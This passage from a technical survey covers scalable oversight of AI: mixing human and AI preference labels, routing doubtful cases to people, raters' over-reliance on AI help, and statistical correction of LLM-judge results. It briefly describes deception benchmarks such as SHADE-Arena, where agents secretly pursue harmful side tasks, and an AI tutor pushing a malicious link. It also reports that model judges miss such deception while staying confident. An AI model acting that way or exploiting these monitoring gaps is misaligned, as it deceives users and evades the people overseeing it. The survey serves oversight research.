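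Human labels are most useful on comparisons that people find clear and the judge gets wrong, and the judge's stated confidence may not identify them. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and a judge chose which of two stories was more like a third, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The judge gave most of its verdicts a 5. When it gave a 4 and people were confident, it agreed with them no more often than chance. A rule that sent people only the pairs the judge rated 3 or below would have missed these.

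### HyPER: predicting which mixture of labels works best

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, avoid having to define "hard" by predicting how good a reward model each mixture of human and AI labels would produce. Their method, HyPER, has four steps:

1. Collect both a human and an AI label for every pair in a dataset.
2. Build many mixtures that take some labels from people and the rest from the AI, train a reward model on each, and record its score on RewardBench.
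3. Fit a formula that predicts the score from the kinds of pairs that went to people, such as how many had long prompts or very similar answers.
4. Use the formula to score new candidate mixtures without training on them, and pick the best.

The formula is a quadratic regression, so the predicted benefit of sending people more pairs of one kind can level off or reverse. For the first step, the team built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with labels from crowdworkers and GPT-4.

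The best mixtures of human and AI labels produced reward models that scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than models trained on either alone. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) reports that human labels on about 37% of MultiPref, with GPT-4 labeling the rest, beat human labels on all of it. Adding human labels beyond the best mixture therefore made the reward model worse, presumably because GPT-4's labels on the remaining pairs were more useful than the crowdworkers'. The best share of human labels might be higher with specialists as raters.

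The approach also worked on HelpSteer2, ChatArena and AlpacaFarm, three datasets the predictor had not been trained on. But the advantage of the mixtures shrank to 2% to 3% when reward models had to pick the best of several answers on other benchmarks. HyPER chooses its mixture to raise the RewardBench score, so some of the larger gain may be specific to that test.

Prompts of moderate complexity, or with moderate safety concerns, gained most from a human label. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a human label and that very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model. In the earlier formula, h_i − a_i is largest for these moderate prompts. A developer who sends people only the most difficult prompts may therefore waste much of the budget.

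### RLTHF: looking for labels that a reward model contradicts

HyPER needs a dataset with both kinds of label before it can start. *RLTHF* starts from AI labels alone and uses a reward model to find the ones that look wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. Developers train a reward model on those labels and calculate, for each pair, the reward of the labelled winner minus the reward of the loser.
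3. They sort the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the reward model agrees strongly with the label, and a negative gap means that it prefers the other answer.
4. They accept the labels at the top and flip those at the extreme bottom.
5. People label a batch of pairs just above the flipped ones.
6. Developers train a new reward model on the accepted and human labels, then repeat the process from the sorting stage.

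The method takes its cut-offs from the shape of the sorted curve. If the gaps stop falling steeply at +2, for example, it accepts labels with gaps above +2 and flips those with gaps below −2. Each round's training set includes every human label four times and leaves out a band of doubtful pairs, which narrows as the labels improve. In a test on one dataset, the reward model's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. Without the repetition and the omitted band, accuracy reached only 75.8% with the same number of human labels per round, about the same as with no human labels.

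The method was tested on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, and on TL;DR, a collection of 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. People had labelled both collections years earlier. On a random quarter of HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. The method used human labels for about 9,700 pairs, which is 6% of the full dataset but 24% of the quarter on which it ran. The final reward model then labelled the rest. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the full dataset.

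The developers then trained policies with DPO on the finished labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the policies' answers with the answers the model gave before preference training.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| *RLTHF* | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as corrected by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
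| All human labels, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The claim that 6% to 7% of the human labels match full human quality depends on the corrected labels in the fourth row. Before the experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped those that differed from its predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They treated the result as the truth and drew the "human" labels for the experiments from it, so the simulated raters never made a mistake and mostly gave labels that a reward model could easily learn. This favours a method that searches for labels that differ from a reward model's predictions. The correction improved the trained policies, so many of the flipped labels probably were wrong. But real raters would supply labels more like the original ones, and correcting those in the same way would require paying for the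 full set first.

### Routing in a production system

Lyu and colleagues built their router for the online furniture retailer Wayfair, where a model checks whether a photograph can serve as a product's main image. It must satisfy eleven rules, such as containing no text and having the product as its main focus. The system can use Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without reasoning, use it with reasoning, or ask a person.

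A small neural network, trained on 6,550 human-labelled examples, predicts the chance that each version of the model is right and the chance that both are wrong. The router sends the comparison to a person when the chance that both are wrong is high, or when neither version is likely enough to be right. Otherwise, it uses reasoning only when the expected gain in accuracy justifies the extra computation. Because the network learns from past errors, it can in principle catch cases where both versions are confident but wrong.

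The model alone was right on 68.0% of the test images without reasoning and 69.3% with it. The router sent 21.7% of the images to people, which raised accuracy to 82.8%, counting every human decision as correct. Sending people a random selection of the same size would have given about 76%, so the router's choice of images accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

A simpler rule that relied on the model's stated confidence reached 82.0% while sending 20.0% of images to people, and its difference from the trained router is well within the margin of error. The trained router had a clearer advantage in reasoning tokens, saving 66% against the simpler rule's 55%. But it missed many of the cases it was built to find. Both versions of the model failed on about 294 of the 1,405 test images, and the router left about 139 of those to the model. When both versions failed on an individual rule,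 it was always a subjective one, such as whether the product is the main focus, and human reviewers may disagree on those too.

### Whose preferences get a human label

When people want different things, the choice of pairs also decides whose preferences the training data represents accurately. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a small model that predicts which answer each of many people would prefer. With a budget to ask about 20% of the comparisons, their method estimates the model's error on each one with the help of three larger models:

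expected error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

p is the small model's probability that the person prefers the first answer, and μ is the larger models' average. If p is 0.5, the expected error is 0.25 whatever the larger models predict. If p is 0.95 and μ is 0.40, the expected error is 0.54. The method therefore ranks a confident prediction that the larger models contradict above an uncertain one.

The method then multiplies the expected error by a weight for each person. The weight can favour a group the developer chooses, people whose preferences the current labels predict badly, or both. In one setting, an improvement for someone whose labels score 0.7 for accuracy counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9. The method updates the scores after each choice, so a person's priority falls once their labels improve.

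On one of the datasets, with every person weighted equally, the labels had these accuracy scores out of 100:

| How the method chose 20% of comparisons | All people | Worst-served 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 |
| Small model's own uncertainty | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| Disagreement among the larger models | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| Expected error | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| Best possible choice | 96.8 | 94.6 |

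Choosing comparisons by the small model's uncertainty was little better than choosing them at random, and no better for the people it served worst. Policies trained on labels chosen by expected error improved 75% to 86% as much as policies trained with true labels for every comparison, while those trained on labels chosen by uncertainty improved 40% to 49% as much.

The weights affected the labels much more than they affected the trained policy. Giving priority to a chosen group and to poorly served people raised the group's label score from 90.4 to 94.4 and lowered the overall average by 0.1. But when Ding and colleagues trained policies with four settings on two datasets, each measure of accuracy for the people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points. The preferences were synthetic, so the results don't show how well the larger models would predict the errors in real people's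 labels. A developer with access to those models could have them label everything, but would then need another source for the second opinion.

### Errors that never look doubtful

Most of these methods assume that a wrong label leaves some sign, such as a split vote, low confidence or a conflict with another model. Many errors do, but *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that models also make "self-consistent" errors, where they give the same wrong answer to a factual question in all of 15 further samples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, a standard measure of variation between samples scored 0.88 at separating Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors from correct answers, but only 0.46 for its self-consistent errors. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so the share of errors that repeated sampling can catch may shrink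 as judges improve.

Reasoning may make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Reasoning also reversed one confidence signal in the 8-billion-parameter model. A higher probability for the final answer went with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with errors when it was on. Nobody has shown that this reversal occurs in judges, but developers who turn on a judge's reasoning should recalibrate the routing threshold.

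Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39. Nine such judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, by the formula given earlier for overlapping rubric criteria. On 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, the equivalent number of independent judges was 2.0.

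The sentence task also shows how much human labeling routing by disagreement would require. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. Sending the other 681 to people would have exposed about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. Some of the 29 may be matters of opinion, since the test included, by design, many items on which people disagree.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between models' errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Two judges that get a comparison without ties wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong verdict, while two models that get a trivia question wrong can easily give different answers.

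Such errors can remain after the split votes go to people. In an invented batch of 10,000 comparisons, the judge gets 1,500 labels wrong. Its votes are split in 900 of these cases, and in the other 600 it votes unanimously for the answer with more formatting. The developers send all 2,000 pairs with split votes to people, who label them perfectly. Accuracy rises from 85% to 94%, but the share of errors that favour formatting rises from 40% to 100%. Random errors would partly have cancelled out, but these 600 all teach the policy to use more formatting.

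Labelling 2,000 pairs at random would have corrected only about 300 errors, but about 120 of those would have involved formatting, probably enough for someone to notice the pattern. That is the reason to keep part of the budget for random audits.

*RLTHF* can even add errors of this kind. If GPT-4o usually prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns that preference and puts the longer answers' undeserved wins at the top of the list, where the method accepts them. When GPT-4o correctly chooses a shorter answer, the reward model may disagree so strongly that the method flips the correct label. People check a sample from the top of the list, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data and can reveal only a large misalignment. Methods that search for more pairs like a known mistake, such as the error-driven retrieval behind Skywork's reward models, can find many such errors, but only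 after someone has found the first.

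## How well people decide the cases sent to them

Sending cases to people helps only where people are more accurate than the judge. In the invented batch in the previous section, every human label was correct. Three studies have compared people and models on questions with known answers. In all three, people made many mistakes, often the same ones as the model.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle router

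Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 crowd workers. The 3,957 items covered tasks such as checking facts, spotting deception by a chatbot and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were:

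| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because using the human answer on those items would correct the model. The 15.5% is the risk, because there the human answer would replace a correct one. A router's accuracy depends on how much of each it picks up:

accuracy = P(AI right) + P(sent to people, people right, AI wrong) − P(sent to people, people wrong, AI right)

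Sending every case to people brings all of the opportunity and all of the risk, and scores 62.5%. An oracle router, a hypothetical router that always chooses a correct source when there is one, would get all of the opportunity and none of the risk, so it would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. Its lead over the better of the two sources always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

The opportunity, meaning the share of items that the model gets wrong and people get right, shrinks when both fail on the same items. People were wrong on 37.5% of items and Sonnet on 34.7%. If those errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 13.0% of items, and the opportunity would be 21.7%. Both were actually wrong on 22.0%, which reduced the opportunity to 12.7%.

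The oracle's accuracy overstates what a real router could achieve because it includes lucky guesses. If two people each decide a comparison pair by flipping a coin, at least one of them is right 75% of the time, but no real router could use their answers to beat 50%.

### Fact-checking, where routing worked

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users, and used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the gold label. Their AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to search the web, quote evidence and give a verdict. They sampled it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted samples, and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining samples that gave the most common verdict. Crowd workers then judged the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 0.62 or lower.

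On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, although the AI was more accurate over the whole set. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of correct labels:

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI alone | AI plus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

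So people added about 30 correct labels, or 1.6% of the total. Each sentence had 5.5 human ratings on average, and raters completed about 25 an hour, so each extra correct label took around two hours of work.

Even perfect raters could have raised the total only to 93.5%, because the AI made about 125 of its 236 errors on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same data they used to measure the gain, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new sentences. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone, so the exact choice was not critical.

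### Broader tasks, where routing gained little

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on 1,886 items from nine datasets, including science questions, long stories and transcripts of deceptive AI assistants. They left out 300 items that GPT-5-mini answered almost perfectly, used 40% of the rest to set routing thresholds, and tested those thresholds on the remaining 952. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, the majority vote of human raters scored 49.9%, and the best routing rule scored 69.3%.

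The gain of 0.4 points amounts to four items, far too few to distinguish from chance. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items. Since the model was 19 points more accurate overall, it must have been right where people were wrong on about 28% of items, roughly three times as many. A router therefore had to be very selective about which items it sent to people, and the rules that Xu and colleagues fitted left 93% to 99% of items with the AI.

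The model's confidence did little to help the router find the 8.9%. Routing needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Calibration isn't enough. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, so a model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well over the whole benchmark, but no better than chance on the deception tasks. The model was wrong on about 40% of the transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a collection in which some AI agents secretly carry out a harmful side task, while its confidence stayed high. Rescaling the confidence can't fix this, because it doesn't change which answers rank above others.

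Routing had more room to improve results in Shi and colleagues' study, but their models' confidence was also an imperfect guide to errors. A correct answer from Sonnet had a 73% chance of receiving higher stated confidence than a wrong one, compared with 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of model with raters, and for each one reported the routing rule that did best on the test items. Even with this advantage, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the AI alone and people alone.

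That comparison is strict, because a developer would not know in advance which source is better on each dataset. Over all 3,163 test items, Sonnet alone was 67.0% accurate, and the best simple rule raised accuracy to 68.0%. An oracle would have reached 79.1%, so the rule achieved about a twelfth of the possible gain.

The individual rules failed in different ways. One sent an item to people only when Gemini's confidence fell below a threshold. It sent them 54 of the 3,163 items, and they corrected 15 of the 418 errors they could have corrected. Another rule compared the agreement among the model's five answers with the agreement among the three raters, and kept the model's answer in a tie. On unsafe instructions to household robots, Sonnet repeatedly gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule missed 39 human corrections.

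Routing questions by their content did no better. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at catching social manipulation, such as an assistant trying to get a researcher's email address, while the model was better at catching suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues wrote these and similar patterns into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and chose who should answer it. Averaged over the eight datasets, this method scored 1.1 points lower than the AI alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

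### Why fact-checking was different

The kind of task seems to explain much of the difference between the three studies. The two later ones both included questions from FACTS Search, a test of facts that people can look up on the web. On those questions, routing helped in much the same way as it had for Jain and colleagues:

| Study and AI | AI alone | People alone | Best routing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
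| Jain and colleagues, trained Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 86.7% | 69.4% | 88.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 80.4% | 86.2% |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 89.2% | 80.4% | 89.6% |

The gain for Sonnet was half of what an oracle would have achieved. The gain was only three questions out of 180 for GPT-5-mini and almost zero for Gemini 3 Flash, so the pattern is only suggestive.

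Tasks that involve looking up facts suit routing. A model that doesn't know a fact tends to give different answers when sampled repeatedly, which lowers its measured confidence, and a person with a search engine can often find the answer when the model could not. Raters in the first two studies could search the web. Shi and colleagues forbade outside help on the robot task, but the other instructions they checked did not clearly address web searches, and they do not know how many raters searched. Searching is less useful on deception tasks, and a model that misreads a conversation may misread it the same way every time, which would keep its measured confidence high.

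Calibrating across several tasks is also harder than calibrating on one. Jain and colleagues needed only one threshold for one kind of question. Shi and colleagues fitted their calibration on several datasets together. Confidence then looked accurate on average, with an error of 4 to 9 percentage points, but the error within individual datasets was 14 to 18 points. A developer routing one kind of task would face the larger error.

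Results also depend on which items are chosen. Jain and colleagues used sentences from ordinary conversations, and the AI was right on 92% of those above the threshold. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were hard for models. Manifund's *Human AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*, the project's funding page, set out to use tasks on which people and AI both score below 70%. Such tasks leave room for improvement, but they also contain many items that both people and AI get wrong, which no router can correct.

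### Helping the raters with AI

If people are too inaccurate on the hard cases, developers can give them an AI assistant. The danger is over-reliance, in which people accept the assistant's mistakes along with its correct answers. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance on the low-confidence sentences, each with a separate group of raters. Three of the groups show the pattern, with accuracy averaged over individual ratings:

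| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained 15 points when it was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The form of help mattered more than the amount, since raters who saw only the evidence gained eight points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong.

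Other attempts to prevent over-reliance were less successful. A bonus that doubled the hourly pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance. Showing raters two write-ups, one for each verdict, prevented it, but accuracy was only 64.9%. Raters may have ignored the write-ups, which contained twice as much text as any other form of help.

In a larger follow-up, the majority vote of raters who saw only the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised total accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that increase probably came from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. The six-point gain in the table is a better estimate of the effect of evidence, because those groups worked at the same time and had similar experience.

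Practice eventually removed the benefit of assistance. By a third wave with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% over the whole set. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the low-confidence sentences, and the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, now made raters less accurate. Routing still worked without assistance, giving an overall accuracy of 90.3%. Developers who use the same raters for months would therefore need to keep testing whether the assistant helps.

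Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help that were more directive. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with short reasons but without stating its confidence. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it had high confidence in.

| Help | All items | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
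| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the opportunity to correct the model fell from 12.7% of items to about 7%. A developer who tracked only the raters' accuracy would have counted Gemini's subtasks as an improvement, even though they made the human labels much less useful for correcting the model.

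The subtasks often repeated the model's opinion in smaller pieces, though they looked like careful deliberation. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Offering alternative answers did not help much either. On the deception test Liar's Bench, raters couldn't see which candidate was Sonnet's top answer. Even so, when that answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of the responses that picked a candidate picked the right one.

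These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because Shi and colleagues have no record of assigning raters to conditions at random. Part of the harm also arose because the assistants could not search the web, while the models in the comparison could on factual questions. On FACTS Search, Sonnet's candidate answers lowered human accuracy by 26 points.

Xu and colleagues found a milder effect when they showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers. On 122 low-confidence items, raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. The assistance mainly failed to help raters catch errors. When the model was wrong, they adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

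In the same study, splitting questions into subtasks produced no correct answers on the test's 17 deception items. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten subtasks on weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On multi-step factual questions, where each step is a separate lookup, the method raised accuracy from 45% to 55%, though on only 20 items.

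The earlier sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people using an unreliable chatbot also did better than they did without it. They could chat with it freely, unlike participants in the three later studies.

### Pairs of chatbot replies

Only one dataset in the three studies consists of comparison pairs, the kind of data usually used in preference training. Shi and colleagues used 800 pairs of chatbot replies from AttuneBench, a test of emotional intelligence, and treated the preference of the person who had the conversation as the correct label. On the 412 test pairs, Sonnet scored 53.4%, Gemini 48.8% and the crowd workers 46.1%, all close to the 50% expected from guessing.

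An oracle choosing between Sonnet's answer and the crowd's would have scored 70.4%. Because an oracle choosing between two coin flips would have scored 75%, most of the apparently large opportunity for routing may be luck that no router could exploit.

People may judge better than Sonnet when the two replies are nearly identical. They were right in 42 of their 67 disagreements with Sonnet on such pairs, but in only 28 of 103 on the other pairs. Sending just the near-identical pairs to people would have corrected 17 more labels than it spoiled and raised accuracy by about four points. A developer could use this pattern, since HyPER's formula can already take the similarity of two replies into account. However, Shi and colleagues found the pattern by looking through the results afterwards, so it needs testing on new pairs.

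Missing context may explain some of the poor scores. In one case, a user asked whether music could have harmful effects, and the reply the user preferred ended by asking about a movie the user had watched. All three unassisted raters chose that reply. Sonnet and Gemini called the movie question irrelevant, and all six raters they assisted chose the other reply. But neither the models nor the raters had access to the earlier conversation, which may have mentioned the movie. Before paying for more labels, a developer would do well to check that raters have the context they need.

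### Experts instead of crowd workers

All three studies hired raters through Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. Xu and colleagues caution that experts could give very different results, especially on subjects such as graduate-level science, where their raters scored 44.3% and GPT-5-mini scored 68.2%. Experts who were right more often would raise the opportunity and lower the risk.

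The gold labels in the fact-checking study came from trained specialists, which suggests that training makes a difference. The study doesn't measure how large that difference is, because it used the specialists' verdicts as the correct answers. Better raters also wouldn't have helped with the 125 errors above the confidence threshold, because the routing rule would never have sent them those sentences.

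Some tasks need more knowledge than any one expert has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2026) suggests asking specialists only to rule out answers they know to be wrong. A cardiologist might be able to reject one of four diagnoses without knowing which of the other three is correct. That only improves the odds of a correct guess from one in four to one in three, so developers would need to combine many such labels. In a comparison of two answers, rejecting one as wrong could settle the label, unless the other is also wrong.

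None of the three studies sent the same low-confidence cases to both experts and crowd workers, so they don't show whether expertise is worth paying for. They also didn't train a policy or a reward model on the combined labels. A gain of one or two points in label accuracy could matter more or less than it seems, depending on which errors it removes. Help that showed people only evidence worked for fact-checking, but it has not been tested on the broader tasks, where it is less obvious what counts as evidence. Shi and colleagues also suggest recording a person's judgment before showing any advice from the AI, but they did not test this.

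Rishub Jain, who worked on all three studies, has since left Google DeepMind to start Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial $11 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Sampura first aims to build better judges by combining people and AI, and to compare them on a public leaderboard. It then plans to study how AI laboratories could use these judges in training and monitoring.

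## Using a small human sample to check and correct the judge

Routing fixes individual labels, but it can't show how often the judge is wrong overall, because the routing rule picks cases that look doubtful. In the invented batch of 10,000 comparisons described earlier, people labelled the 2,000 pairs with split votes and found errors in 900 of them, or 45%, which is three times the judge's true overall rate of 15%. Those labels also don't measure the judge's accuracy on the 8,000 pairs it settled alone, where 600 errors remain.

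A separate random audit can measure the error rate on the accepted pairs. If people label a random 200 of the 8,000, they should find about 15 errors, which puts the rate at roughly 5% to 12%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the batch then gives the overall rate: 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 15%.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows how much a sample of hard cases can mislead. An automatic scorer checked whether chatbots made unsupported claims about invented cities, films and scientists. Its F1 score (which reflects both missed claims and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect scorer) was 0.669 on 550 responses that over-represented difficult cases, but 0.916 on 288 responses balanced across models and prompts. The hard sample also reversed a comparison between two prompts. The prompt that drew more unsupported claims in the balanced sample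 looked safer in the hard one. An AI model supplied the reference labels, so these figures are better evidence of the effect of sampling than of the scorer's true accuracy.

A random audit can give some cases a higher chance of selection than others. *Metric Match* (2026) describes methods that sample the most informative cases more often and reweight the results. For example, if people audit 10% of the pairs in which the longer answer won and 1% of the others, each audited pair from the first group counts as 10 pairs and each from the second counts as 100. Every pair must have some chance of selection, and developers must know that chance.

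Unequal sampling helps when errors are rare. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of job postings have the feature researchers are looking for, and a model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 misses. The paper recommends sampling both the postings the model flagged and those it didn't, with extra checks where misses are likely.

Developers also need to repeat the audit as the policy changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on which agent it is evaluating, so an audit of an earlier policy may not apply to the current one.

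### Correcting the judge's average

The audit can also correct the judge's results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of human labels with many model predictions, without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. Applied to a win rate, the method takes the judge's average over N cases and adds the average difference between human and judge on n audited cases:

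corrected rate = (1/N) Σ judge_i + (1/n) Σ (human_j − judge_j)

Suppose the judge compares a new model with an old one on 10,000 prompts, and the new model wins 60% of the time. People and the judge both label another 200 random comparisons, using 1 if the new model wins and 0 if it loses. They disagree on 40 of them, or 20%. The judge favoured the new model in 25 of those, and people favoured it in the other 15. The average difference between the human label and the judge's is (15 − 25)/200, or −5 percentage points, so the corrected win rate is 55%.

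If the judge also gave the new model 60% of the audited comparisons, the possible estimates are:

| Estimate | Win rate | 95% margin of error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | ±1.0 points | – |
| 200 human labels alone | 55% | ±6.9 points | 200 |
| Plain correction | 55% | ±6.2 points | 245 |
| Correction with the best weighting | 55% | ±5.6 points | 306 |

The judge's margin of error is the smallest, but it ignores the judge's bias, so labelling more cases with the judge would only narrow the range around the wrong number. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) therefore warns researchers never to run statistical tests on raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect".

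The plain correction improves only slightly on the human labels because most of its uncertainty comes from the 200 audited cases:

variance = Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n = 0.24/10,000 + 0.1975/200 ≈ 0.00101

The variance with human labels alone is 0.2475/200, or 0.00124. That is 1.22 times as large, which makes the 200 labels worth about 245.

Weighting the correction can give a more precise estimate from the same human labels. Suppose that, by chance, the judge favours the new model in 63% of the audited cases instead of 60%. The plain correction subtracts all three extra points from the human-only estimate. But people preferred the new model in 79% of the cases where the judge did and in 19% of the others, a gap of 60 points, so three extra points of judge wins predict only about 1.8 extra points of human wins. *PPI++* (2023) accounts for this by using a weight to set how much of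 the correction to apply, from zero (the human-only estimate) to one (the plain correction). The best weight here is 0.59. It would be zero if the judge's labels were unrelated to people's.

Even with the best weighting, the range is 49.4% to 60.6%, so 200 labels aren't enough to show that the new model is better. If the estimate stayed at 55%, about 250 labels would be enough, compared with 380 without the judge.

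Developers who check the results after every batch of labels need wider ranges, because an ordinary 95% range is designed for a single check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers ranges that stay valid however often developers check. In simulations, these ranges stayed valid with human labels on 5%, 10% or 15% of cases, and also when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82.

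*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes another correction, which uses human labels to estimate how often the judge recognises true wins and true losses, then adjusts the judge's average using those rates. It needs many more labels when the judge's accuracy is close to chance. Crayton tried a correction of this kind with 48 labels per prompt and estimated a difference of 3.2 points between two prompts, but the range, from −14.6 to +19.7, was too wide to be useful.

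### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can beat the best weighting if it has only yes-or-no judge labels and a random sample of human ones. The value of each human label rises by at most

gain ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. In the example ρ² is 0.354, so the 200 labels could never be worth more than about 310, however many cases the judge labelled.

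The main theorem covers a judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it evaluates. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the gain is at most two, so using the judge can cut the number of human labels needed by at most half.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. Approving every answer would be just as accurate. The gain is highest, at 1.8, if the judge's 100 mistakes are all false alarms, so that it flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and flags 50 right ones, the gain falls to 1.25.

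A judge can agree with the correct verdicts most of the time and still save no human labels. Because 90% of this model's answers are correct, a judge that approved a random 90% of them would agree with the correct verdicts 82% of the time, and its average would exactly match the model's true score. But developers would have to measure the model's score themselves to find that out.

A weaker judge can rank better models lower. Suppose a new model correctly answers a yes-or-no question that its predecessor and the judge both got wrong. The judge marks the correct answer wrong, so the new model's score falls.

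These limits matter most for new frontier models, which may be better than every available judge. If evaluating such a model would take 1,000 specialist labels without a judge, it still takes at least 500 with one. Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. Using a judge saved less than half the labels except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts saved more labels on MMLU, but still less than half for models close to or above the judge's level.

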